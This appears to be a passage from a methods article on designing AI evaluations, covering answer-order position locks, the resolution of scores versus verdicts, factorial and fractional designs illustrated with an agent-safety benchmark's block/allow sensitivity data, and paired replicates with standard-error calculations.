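| Invented committed model | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0 points |

Opus has the same average as the neutral model, although Opus's replies did not depend on what the letters stood for. Won and colleagues call this a *position lock*. If the tester had used only one order, Opus would have looked completely committed to one side. The last column distinguishes Opus from the neutral model, but averaging discards that information.

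The problem carries over to any score built on these averages. Won and colleagues use an index of how strongly a model commits to one side, whichever side that is:

extremity = average over dilemmas of |P − 0.5| × 2

P is the counterbalanced share of draws for one side. The index is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if every dilemma splits evenly. A low value can mean the model is balanced or that it keeps choosing the same letter.

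Won and colleagues therefore counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders. They also retested the three models with the lowest extremity through other access routes. The first route in the table is a command-line client for the two Claude models and an agent program with a tight output limit for DeepSeek.

| Model | Extremity: client / API / API with reasoning | Share locked: client / API / API with reasoning |
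|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.39 / 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 / 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.28 / 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 / – / 0.63 | 1.00 / – / 0.22 |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and Opus 0.34 through the clients used in the original comparison, a gap of about 0.6. The gap was 0.3 through the API, so switching from the clients to the API removed about half of the apparent difference in commitment.

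The reason for the change is less clear. Opus's extremity was higher in the API than in the client, even though reasoning was off in both. Even in the reasoning condition, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts. The client's hidden system prompt is a plausible cause, but when Won and colleagues added a typical agent prompt to the API, Opus's answers changed without becoming more like the client's.

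### How much of the lock is real

Across the nine models, extremity and the share of locked dilemmas correlate at −0.986. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because a locked dilemma averages near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity. Extremity can therefore hardly exceed 1 minus the locked share. With 11 of 18 dilemmas locked, Opus could reach only about 0.39, and it scored 0.34. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the repeated tests.

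Some dilemmas will also look locked by chance. With 20 draws per order, a model that chooses A or B with equal probability gets a majority of A's with probability 0.412, a majority of B's with the same probability, and otherwise a tie. It gets the same majority in both orders with probability 0.412² + 0.412² = 0.339, or in about 6 of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that. Sonnet's 9 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues leave its case undetermined.

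By the same standard, Opus's later counts of 7 locked dilemmas through the API and 4 with reasoning are not enough on their own to show that any lock remained. Comparing the two orders dilemma by dilemma would be more informative than counting majorities, since 20 B's out of 20 in both orders is much stronger evidence of a lock than 11 out of 20.

A missing option can also produce a false lock if the parser mistakes refusals for choices. The dilemmas offered no way to decline, and on one of them Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies. The original parser counted stray A's and B's in those replies as answers, which made the dilemma look locked. Won and colleagues now count only replies that begin with A or B.

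These problems affect the measured strength of a model's commitment more than the side it takes. A fully locked model averages 0.5, which favours neither side, so a lock cannot explain why two models clearly favour opposite answers. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5, for example, took opposite sides on ten dilemmas, each by a margin of more than 0.1. But the side can still depend on the rest of the interface. Opus changed sides on four dilemmas between the client and the API. When the Korean dilemmas were translated into English, each of eight models changed sides on between two and six of them, though some of these may be near-ties.

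### Resolution: verdicts and scores

Two models that would put the risk of an action at 45% and 55% could give opposite answers to a yes/no question about whether it is risky. Two that would put it at 55% and 95% could both answer yes, which would hide the larger difference between them.

*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) shows that resolution can also determine which of two evaluators looks better. The study compared a small specialised "auditor" model of 146 million parameters with a leading general model acting as judge. Both assessed the same 720 replies, half of which came from prompts designed to induce a fault such as sycophancy. They judged whether each reply came from such a prompt (*exposure*) and whether the fault appeared in it (*manifestation*).

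The table gives each evaluator's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A yes/no verdict produces many ties, which puts it at a disadvantage against a continuous score.

| Answer format | Exposure: auditor / judge | Manifestation: auditor / judge |
|---|---|---|
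| Auditor gives a score, judge says yes or no | 0.804 / 0.718 | 0.690 / 0.811 |
| Both give a score | 0.804 / 0.834 | 0.690 / 0.958 |
| Both say yes or no | 0.736 / 0.718 | 0.660 / 0.811 |

In the first row, the auditor does better on exposure and the judge does better on manifestation. When the answer formats are matched, the judge still does better on manifestation, but the small differences on exposure are no longer statistically significant. The auditor's lead on exposure depended on having a finer answer scale than the judge.

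In the comparison where both the auditor and the judge give a score, the judge also received a new question for each target, so its improvement could come from the new wording, the finer answer scale, or both. The yes/no comparison isolates the effect of the scale better because Shin changed only the auditor's output. That change alone cut the auditor's lead on exposure from 0.086 to 0.018.

Resolution does not explain everything. Relative to the judge, the auditor does better on exposure than on manifestation by 0.207, 0.237 and 0.169 in the three rows, all statistically significant differences. Part of this may come from how Shin labelled the replies. A single automatic judge decided whether each fault had appeared, so the leading model may do well on manifestation partly because it is similar to that judge and tends to agree with it.

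When every system gets the same scale, the scale's resolution seems to affect their scores more than their rankings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied the format, range and sign of the scales on which language models rate texts. Scores moved by about a tenth of the scale, and about one text in five changed category. Switching between scales with and without negative numbers moved scores the least but changed the category of the most texts, because even a small shift can move a score across a nearby boundary.

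*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate eight models' answers to two benchmarks on six numerical scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and −2.35 to 7.85. The average scores differed between scales even after conversion to a common one, but on both benchmarks the ranking of the models was the same on every scale. A tester can have some confidence in a ranking from a single scale, at least for averages over many answers. It is much riskier to compare one model's score on a 0–5 scale with another's on a 0–100 scale, or to count how many answers score above a cut-off.

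## Factorial designs: main effects and interactions

Real interfaces seldom differ in only one factor. A company that turns its chatbot into an agent may rewrite the instructions, connect the model to tools and give it more actions, all in one release. Testing each change separately may not be enough to predict their joint effect, because one change can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of another. Measuring these interactions requires a *factorial design*, an experiment that tests the factors in combination.

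### Changing one factor at a time

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Researchers sent smokers text messages to help them quit. Some messages were meant to improve smokers' capability to stop, and others their opportunity. The table shows how many of 1,310 smokers reported a month later that they had not smoked for seven days.

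| | Without opportunity messages | With opportunity messages |
|---|---|---|
| Without capability messages | 41% | 43% |
| With capability messages | 43% | 31% |

A researcher who changed one factor at a time would compare the 41% group with each of the 43% groups. Each kind of message would seem to help slightly, so the researcher might expect sending both to raise the figure to 45%. Only the fourth cell, which this researcher would never have run, shows that sending both did worse than sending neither.

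### The two-by-two formulas

Suppose A and B are two factors that can each be absent or present, which gives four cells: neither, A only, B only and both. The statistician Frank Yates defined the main effect of A in 1935 as the average of its effects without and with B:

main effect of A = ½ × [(A only − neither) + (both − B only)]

The interaction is the difference between the same two effects:

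interaction = (both − B only) − (A only − neither)

For the capability messages, the main effect is ½ × [(43 − 41) + (31 − 43)] = −5 points, and the interaction is −12 − 2 = −14 points. Swapping the roles of A and B generally changes the main effect but never the interaction.

Yates also halved the interaction, which would make it −7 here. This is convenient because adding the interaction to the main effect gives the effect with the opportunity messages (−5 − 7 = −12), and subtracting it gives the effect without them (−5 + 7 = 2). Other researchers, including Chen and colleagues, don't halve it. Two papers can therefore report interactions that differ by a factor of two for identical data, so the formula is worth checking.

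A factorial design also uses its data efficiently. With 400 replies spread evenly over four cells, each main effect compares 200 replies with 200 others. If a tester spread the 400 replies over a baseline and two single changes, each comparison would have about 133 replies on each side. Ronald Fisher, who developed these designs for agricultural research, also wrote that a conclusion has "a wider inductive basis" if the experimenter has varied the other conditions. For example, a wording effect measured both in chat and through tools supports a broader claim than one measured as precisely in chat alone.

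Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. An interaction, measured as the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of another, has twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many replies. Walwyn and colleagues recount that the statistician Jerzy Neyman raised this problem in 1935 when he argued against factorial experiments. He said that experimenters usually want to know the separate effects, that main effects can differ greatly from these, and that interactions are "practically undetectable" in small experiments. Yates replied that nobody can detect an interaction without a factorial experiment, and later criticised experimenters who vary one factor and guess the levels of the rest.

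Both made a valid point that applies to AI evaluation. Failing to detect an interaction in a small factorial study does not show that there is none. But model replies cost much less than harvests, so a tester can often afford the extra replicates that Neyman's agricultural colleagues could not.

### When the model is one of the factors

To decide whether a difference belongs to the models, a tester can treat the model as one factor and the interface as the other:

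interaction = (A's lead over B at interface 1) − (A's lead over B at interface 2)

The interaction is the difference between one model's leads over the other under the two interfaces. It is zero when the interface changes both models' scores equally. The two leads equal the average lead plus and minus half the interaction, so the models swap places when half the interaction is larger than the average lead, ignoring signs. In the earlier example, A led by 50 points in text and trailed by 10 with tools, so the average lead was 20 and half the interaction was 30.

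This explains why some studies find stable rankings even though wording affects the scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompt variants. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 spread between the best and worst models. The top and bottom groups stayed apart, but models in the middle often changed places. Their scores were so close that a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several positions.

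*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models. For most pairs of models, how well a prompt worked on one was only weakly related to how well it worked on the other, so prompt and model interacted. The choice of model still usually mattered more than the choice of prompt.

Crossings are more common in other settings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to language models that graded other models' answers. On the question-answering task SQuAD v2, models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. On the dialogue task MTBench, they never changed. Each task had only 100 samples, so some of the changes on SQuAD v2 may have been between nearly equal models. When the gap between two models is large, testers can reasonably worry less about small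 wording changes, but they have to measure the interaction to know whether it is small.

### One changed fact and three ways to respond

The interactions in SameFact, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, are large enough to change which model looks safer. In each of its 300 safe/unsafe pairs, the fact that changes concerns one of four things:

- whether an authorisation record covers the action;
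- whether a rule permits it;
- whether it has a harmful property or consequence, such as exposing individual medical data;
- whether it falls within the agreed scope or consent.

Each type has 75 pairs, spread over software repositories, data handling and access control. Two people checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 105 on all five criteria. Their most common doubt was whether the supposedly unsafe version involved a violation. Such pairs could lower every model's score, but each model received the same ones through every interface.

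The six models responded in three ways: with an ALLOW or BLOCK verdict (*judgment*), as an agent that could only make the proposed call or stop (*checkpoint*), and as an agent that continued the task and could also make a different call (*open action*). Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the changed fact affected each response, which they call sensitivity:

judgment sensitivity = % BLOCK when unsafe − % BLOCK when safe

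action sensitivity = % making the proposed call when safe − % making it when unsafe

A sensitivity of 100 points means the model always responds to the fact as it should, and 0 means the fact makes no difference to its average response.

| Model | Judgment | Checkpoint | Open action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
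| Mistral | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

All six models were less sensitive in open action than in judgment, by amounts ranging from 16 points for Mistral to 57 for GLM. GLM was 4.9 points more sensitive than Mistral in judgment but 36.0 points less sensitive in open action, a reversal known as a crossing interaction. Qwen fell from 73.2 to 42.0 but ranked first in both conditions.

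The drop in a model's sensitivity from judgment to open action also depends on the type of fact changed, so no fixed correction would convert its judgments into predictions about its actions. When the changed fact was an explicit rule, Qwen's sensitivity fell from 94.5 to 79.6 points, while DeepSeek's fell from 88.3 to 5.8. For facts about scope or consent, DeepSeek's fell only from 32.0 to 22.7.

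These comparisons cannot show which part of the interface is responsible. The model's role, the question and the possible responses all change between judgment and open action. Even between the checkpoint and open action, the model is no longer told that it is at a checkpoint and, at the same time, becomes able to make a different call.

### Crossing the framing with the available actions

Chen and colleagues separated these two changes by running all four combinations on the same 300 pairs. They collected three replies from each model to each version in each combination, 43,200 in total. In the table, "options" is the effect of allowing the model only to make the proposed call or stop, and "framing" is the effect of telling it that it is at a checkpoint. The interaction is the difference between one change's effect with the other and its effect without the other, not divided by two.

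| Model | Checkpoint, restricted | Checkpoint, open | Continuing, restricted | Continuing, open | Options | Framing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | +13.1 | +13.1 | +12.1 |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | −4.3 | +10.9 | +28.0 |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | −6.3 | +16.4 | +18.9 |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | +3.7 | +29.3 | +13.4 |
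| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | +20.4 | +11.1 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | −0.4 | +8.4 | +16.1 |

Mistral's effects follow from its four cells:

options = ½ × [(44.8 − 35.1) + (19.9 − 38.2)] = ½ × (9.7 − 18.3) = −4.3

framing = ½ × [(44.8 − 19.9) + (35.1 − 38.2)] = ½ × (24.9 − 3.1) = +10.9

interaction = (44.8 − 35.1) − (19.9 − 38.2) = 9.7 + 18.3 = +28.0

Restricting Mistral's options raised its sensitivity by 9.7 points at the checkpoint and lowered it by 18.3 points when the model continued the task. The main effect of −4.3 points is the average of these two changes.

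Changing one factor at a time would lead to contradictory conclusions about Mistral, depending on the starting cell. Suppose a tester starts with the ordinary agent setting, where the model continues the task with open options and scores 38.2. Adding the checkpoint framing lowers the score to 35.1, and restricting the options instead lowers it to 19.9. Both changes seem harmful, and subtracting both losses from the starting score predicts 16.8 for the combination. The combination actually scores 44.8, the highest of the four cells. Another tester, who starts from that cell and removes one feature at a time, sees the score fall both times and concludes that both features help.

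The framing effect is positive in all six models, while the effect of restricting the options is positive in three, negative in two and indistinguishable from zero in MiniMax. Chen and colleagues tested whether the interaction differs between models and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁷², so chance is not a plausible explanation for the variation. The interaction is also estimated less precisely than the main effects, a problem that worried Neyman. For Qwen, the 95% intervals, which allow for repeated replies to the same pair, extend about 2.4 points either side of the main effects and 4.7 points either side of the interaction.

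### Mistral's lead over DeepSeek

Chen and colleagues publish the cells for each model but do not subtract one model from another. Doing that subtraction for Mistral and DeepSeek gives the following leads for Mistral:

| | Restricted options | Open options | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 44.8 − 41.1 = +3.7 | 35.1 − 32.8 = +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Continuing the task | 19.9 − 42.1 = −22.2 | 38.2 − 9.7 = +28.5 | +3.2 |

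Mistral's lead averages about 3.1 points over the four cells. Its leads in the two checkpoint cells are close to that average. When the models continue the task, it has a large lead in one cell and a large deficit in the other, each about 25 points from the average. In an ordinary agent, Mistral would therefore be far more sensitive to the safety fact than the other model if the agent had open options, and far less sensitive if the agent could only make the proposed call or stop. Someone who used the average to choose between the models would expect them to behave almost alike.

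The large differences appear only when all three factors (model, framing and options) are kept separate. In the last column, which averages over the two sets of options, Mistral leads by about 3 points under both framings. A tester who varied only the framing and pooled the options would find almost no interaction between model and framing, and might conclude that Mistral has a small, reliable lead. In a *three-way interaction*, the interaction between two factors depends on a third. Here the interaction between framing and options is +28.0 points in Mistral and −24.1 in DeepSeek, a difference of 52.1 points.

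### What the framing effect is an effect of

A factorial design can separate the effects of different factors, but not the effects of several changes combined within one factor. The checkpoint framing combines three cues: a decision only, no tool run and no further turn. Any one cue might make the model more careful, or the cues might work only in combination. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the whole framing and not to any particular phrase. Separating the effects of the cues would take a further experiment that crosses them.

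The options factor has a subtler problem, because Chen and colleagues worded the restriction differently under the two framings. At the checkpoint, they asked for a "binary admission decision" and told the model not to propose another call. Without the checkpoint, they wrote that "the only permitted next action is the exact candidate tool call" and told the model to stop if it would not take that action. A model could read "permitted" to mean that somebody had already approved the call. Four of the six models (Mistral, Gemma, GLM and MiniMax) had their lowest sensitivity in this restricted cell without the checkpoint, as one would expect if the sentence encouraged them to go ahead. Some of the interaction between framing and options may therefore come from that sentence. Using the same sentence in both restricted cells would show how much.

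Models' use of the new actions is also unlikely to explain why opening the options mattered. Models took these actions in only 111 replies, and DeepSeek never took them. Yet DeepSeek's sensitivity fell from 42.1 to 9.7 when it continued the task with open options, so opening the options must have affected how it chose between making the proposed call and stopping. The available actions and the text describing them changed together, so either could have caused this.

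### Rewriting the cells as effects

With more factors, testers need a systematic way to list all the main effects and interactions. The *Walsh decomposition* does this by giving the two levels of each factor the signs + and −. Mistral's four cells show how it works:

| Cell | Framing | Options | Framing × options | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, restricted | + | + | + | 44.8 |
| Checkpoint, open | + | − | − | 35.1 |
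| Continuing, restricted | − | + | − | 19.9 |
| Continuing, open | − | − | + | 38.2 |

The third column of signs is the product of the first two. Each column's coefficient is the average of the four scores after multiplying them by that column's signs. For framing, this gives (44.8 + 35.1 − 19.9 − 38.2) / 4 = 5.45. The coefficient for options is −2.15, the one for the product is 7.0, and the plain average of the scores is 34.5. The framing and options coefficients are half the main effects, and the product coefficient is a quarter of the unhalved interaction.

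Adding the coefficients with the signs shown in a row gives that cell's exact score. For the first row, 34.5 + 5.45 − 2.15 + 7.0 = 44.8. The decomposition therefore keeps all the information in the cell scores and requires no assumptions about how the factors work.

It also shows where the variation comes from. The squares of the three coefficients other than the average add up to 83.3, which is the variance of the four scores. The interaction contributes 7.0² = 49, or 59% of the variance. The square root of the variance, 9.1 points, is a typical distance between a cell's score and the average.

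The same calculation also works for leads. Mistral's lead over DeepSeek averages 3.1 points, and the coefficients are −0.1 for framing, −12.3 for options and +13.0 for their interaction. The typical distance from the average is 17.9 points, almost six times the average lead.

### Eight interfaces for one comparison

In *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, Du (2026) applied the decomposition to three factors. The study compared two ways of choosing documents for a fact-checking system. BM25 ranks documents by matching words, and BGE is a neural network that reorders such a ranking. A language model reads up to three of the chosen documents and decides whether they support or refute a claim. If the model is right more often with BGE's documents, BGE seems to be the better method.

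Du varied three features of the answer format: which letter stood for "supports", whether the letters were A and B or X and Y, and which answer came first. Each factor had two levels, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 interfaces. Du decomposed BGE's lead over BM25 into eight coefficients: the average, three for the single factors, three for pairs of factors and one for all three together. Every coefficient other than the average therefore measures how BGE's lead depends on the interface.

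Four small open models read documents for claims from two collections, FEVER and RAGuard. Six of the eight model-collection combinations formed the main test. Before running it, Du decided that a typical variation above 1.5 percentage points would count as material. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals for the variation are wider because they are adjusted for testing many coefficients at once.

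| Claims and reader | BGE's average lead | Typical variation across interfaces | Part due to interactions between interface factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Qwen | 4.0 (1.8 to 6.2) | 2.5 (0.1 to 5.7) | 2.5 (0.1 to 5.2) |
| FEVER, Mistral | 1.7 (−0.3 to 3.6) | 1.6 (0.0 to 4.5) | 0.3 (0.0 to 2.0) |
| FEVER, Llama | 2.5 (1.2 to 3.9) | 0.6 (0.0 to 3.1) | 0.6 (0.0 to 2.6) |
| FEVER, Gemma | 0.2 (−2.1 to 2.5) | 0.4 (0.0 to 2.9) | 0.4 (0.0 to 2.5) |
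| RAGuard, Llama | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.8) | 0.5 (0.0 to 2.9) | 0.4 (0.0 to 2.3) |
| RAGuard, Gemma | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | 0.3 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.2 (0.0 to 1.1) |

The interval for the variation did not lie entirely above 1.5 points in any of the six settings, and no two interfaces clearly favoured opposite methods. An unusual result in an earlier experiment had prompted the study, but that result did not turn out to be part of a general pattern. Du rightly avoids concluding that the answer interface makes no difference, because the evidence was precise enough to rule out material interactions between the three factors only for Gemma on RAGuard. The interval for Qwen on FEVER includes variations larger than BGE's average lead.

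The contrast with SameFact may arise partly because the same model read both methods' documents. If Qwen is biased towards the letter A, that bias is present with both BM25 and BGE documents, so much of its effect cancels. When a tester compares two different models, each has its own biases. Du's changes were also much smaller than turning an evaluator into an agent, and they concern only forced choices, where Du compared the probabilities of the two labels. When the models wrote their answers freely, up to 79% of the answers disagreed with those forced choices, with the highest rate in Mistral.

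The decomposition also shows the effect of partial counterbalancing. Averaging over both assignments of the letters removes the coefficient for assignment and every interaction that includes it, but leaves the effects of the letter pair, the order and their interaction unchanged. For Qwen on FEVER, almost all the estimated variation came from interactions, so a tester who looked only at the three main effects would have missed nearly all of it.

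### Running half the cells

Each added two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so five factors need 32 cells and ten need 1,024. A *fractional factorial design* saves money by running only some of them, but certain effects then become impossible to tell apart.

Take wording, channel and options, with two levels each. A half fraction runs four of the eight cells, chosen so that each level of each factor appears twice. In this invented example, the percentages are a model's refusal rates, and the tester runs only the cells marked with a star:

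| Channel and options | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Text, two answers | 60* | 60 |
| Text, three answers | 40 | 40* |
| Tool, two answers | 40 | 40* |
| Tool, three answers | 60* | 60 |

Each row shows that wording has no effect. But the tester sees 60% in both cells with the original wording and 40% in both with the paraphrase, and concludes that paraphrasing lowers refusals by 20 points. The real cause is an interaction between channel and options. In these four cells, the sign for wording always equals the product of the signs for channel and options, so no analysis can separate the two. As NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, shows, the same happens to every factor in this design:

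- measured wording effect = wording + channel × options
- measured channel effect = channel + wording × options
- measured options effect = options + wording × channel

The interactions here are halved, following Yates's definition. The two parts of a measured effect can also cancel. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which uses a larger fractional design, warns that a small measured effect may consist of two large contributions with opposite signs.

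SameFact's results show that this can reverse the ranking of two models. MiniMax scored higher than Mistral in all four cells, by 6 points on average. Suppose a tester treats the model as the third factor and runs a half fraction. The tester runs Mistral in two cells (at the checkpoint with restricted options, and continuing the task with open options) and MiniMax in the other two. Mistral then averages (44.8 + 38.2) / 2 = 41.5 and MiniMax (40.9 + 32.1) / 2 = 36.5. Mistral appears to lead by 5 points, although it scored lower in every cell, because the estimate of the model effect now includes the interaction between framing and options. To compare models, a tester should therefore run every model in the same cells, even if those cells cover only some of the interface combinations.

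### When a fraction is good enough

A half fraction is acceptable if the interactions it mixes with the main effects are small, an assumption NIST calls "sparsity of effects". Experience in a field can support this assumption, and Li's *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* examined such regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. But engineering experience is weak evidence about prompts. *TCARD* (2026), which develops screening designs for prompts, cites earlier work showing that one prompting technique can strengthen, weaken or cancel another. In SameFact, even the halved interaction between framing and options was larger than the main effect of options in four of the six models.

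Running only a fraction of the cells is safer when there are more factors. With five factors, a well-chosen half of the 32 cells mixes each main effect only with the interaction of the other four, and each two-factor interaction only with a three-factor one. Statisticians call this *resolution V*. Interactions among three or four factors are often small enough to ignore, though the Mistral–DeepSeek comparison shows that a three-way interaction involving the model can be very large. Daniel's paper for the Third Berkeley Symposium saw little risk in studying eight two-level factors with a quarter of the 256 cells.

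Fractional designs also work well for screening, which means finding factors worth testing properly. Walwyn and colleagues describe the ENACT experiment, which used 32 of 64 combinations to screen six changes to the feedback hospitals receive from clinical audits, and left the promising ones for later trials. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used 16 of 32 combinations of training settings to look for main effects only, then examined interactions in a separate experiment. An evaluator could likewise screen a dozen features of a prompt, then cross the few that matter with every model.

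Cells can also go missing by accident. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned 242 configurations of a document-search system, but rate limits and technical problems reduced this to 167. The remaining cells were enough to estimate the main effects and 28 two-way interactions. They gave no information about one of the four document-processing methods, which the researchers had dropped because of its cost. A tester who loses cells has to check again which effects the design can separate.

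If a half fraction gives a surprising result, the tester can run the other half, as NIST recommends for separating two-factor interactions. In the missing cells, MiniMax would lead Mistral by 17.1 points. Averaging that with Mistral's apparent 5-point lead gives MiniMax's true average lead of about 6 points. With all eight cells, the tester can also see that the interaction caused the discrepancy.

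## Paired replicates

A factorial design specifies which cells to run, but the tester still has to decide which items go into each cell and how many replies to collect per item. These choices determine how small a difference the experiment can detect.

### What to pair and what to repeat

A tester who pairs two models or two interfaces can match four things:

- the *item*, such as the same harmful request;
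- the *starting state*, which for an agent includes the files or web pages in front of it and the history of earlier steps;
- the *option order*, so that both models see the same answer under the letter A;
- the *random seed*, a number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices (this works for a simulated environment but seldom for the model itself).

The tester averages each model's draws on an item and subtracts one average from the other, because the replicates within a cell are not matched one to one. The third draw from model A, for example, has no special connection with the third draw from model B.

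*Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a conference tutorial by Hermann, Hu and Mozer, analyses the same ten scores in two ways. Model A averages 51 over five tests and model B averages 41. If the models took different tests, the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), because the scores range from 10 to 80. If both models took the same five tests, their scores can be paired as 80 and 70, 25 and 10, 70 and 60, 45 and 40, and 35 and 25. A scores higher on every test, by 5 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.003).

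### The standard error of a paired difference

Suppose that model A refuses 60% of 200 harmful requests and model B refuses 50% of the same requests, with one reply per request. The *standard error* of the 10-point gap is the typical amount by which the gap would vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new requests of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

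SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across requests, and it is high when the models tend to refuse the same requests. The standard error of a yes/no score with rate p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.46 points for A and 3.54 for B.

- With r = 0, the standard error of the gap is √(12.0 + 12.5) = 4.9 points, and the gap is 2.0 standard errors.
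- With r = 0.6, it is √(12.0 + 12.5 − 14.7) = 3.1 points, and the same gap is 3.2 standard errors.

Counting the requests shows where the extra precision comes from:

| Correlation | Both refuse | Only A refuses | Only B refuses | Neither refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 89 | 31 | 11 | 69 |

Model A refuses 120 requests and model B refuses 100 in both rows. Only the requests on which the models disagree contribute to this gap, so only those provide evidence of a difference. A 60–40 split of 100 disagreements is borderline, but a 31–11 split of 42 would rarely happen by chance.

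Pairing doesn't change the 10-point gap. It adds no precision if the models' refusals are unrelated, and if the models tend to refuse different requests, the correct standard error is larger than 4.9.

### When more draws stop helping

With several draws per request, the tester can separate two sources of noise. The true gap between the models differs from one request to another, and each model's reply to the same request varies from draw to draw. For K draws per model on each of n items, Miller's analysis gives

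variance of the gap = (V_items + V_draws / K) / n

V_items is the variance of the true gap across items. V_draws is the sum of the two models' sampling variances for a single draw. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

In the example with a correlation of 0.6, V_items and V_draws add up to 0.196. Suppose V_items is 0.04 and V_draws is 0.156. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for two ways of using the same number of replies.

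| Replies per model | More draws on the same 200 requests | New requests, one draw each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 800 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 3,200 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

At four draws per request (800 replies), the two sources of noise are about equal. Beyond that, extra draws help less and less, and the standard error cannot fall below 1.4 points however many are added. New requests reduce both sources of noise, so they are the better choice whenever the tester can get them. Extra draws are useful when good requests are scarce or expensive to write.

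In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates the smallest gap that a tester can detect 80% of the time. Drawing ten answers per question instead of one would reduce that gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller sets V_items to 1/9, but the stated assumptions imply 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of answering each one correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At the usual temperature, the variance of its scores is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 from sampling. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the sampling noise disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 drawing more answers per question cannot reduce it. Changing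 the temperature may also alter the model's behaviour.

### How much noise comes from the draws

The table uses an invented split between items and draws. Wang (2025) estimated the real split in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Wang calls the two sources "data noise" (from the items) and "prediction noise" (from the draws). In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

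Pairing and averaging over draws therefore work best together. The table shows Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for a typical pair of models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one draw | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many draws | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one draw | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many draws | 1–2 | 2–4 |

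Pairing removes the noise from differences in difficulty between problems, which averaging alone would leave, and averaging reduces the sampling noise that remains. Wang used the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The gap was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison with one answer per problem. Averaging over five successive versions from each run raised it to 3.5.

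Wang also found that on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap, with one draw per question, is close to the standard error of a single model's score. In the refusal example this would be about 3.5 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Readers can therefore judge a gap on a leaderboard that gives only total scores.

These results come only from tests with correct answers, and Wang did not study refusals or preferences. A model that always refuses a certain request has no sampling noise on that request, so extra draws would be wasted.

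Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With enough draws, B is clearly better on average, although both would score 100% if a program took the majority answer over many draws. For refusals, the average is usually the right quantity because a user who sends a request once gets a single draw, but the tester still has to decide whether a one-point difference matters.

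### Repeated draws are not new items

A tester who samples 16 replies to each of 200 requests has 3,200 replies per model. Treating them as replies to 3,200 different requests would give a standard error of 0.8 points, when the correct figure is 1.6. Sixteen replies to a question about picking locks give a good estimate of how the model handles that question, but not of how it handles a question about poisons.

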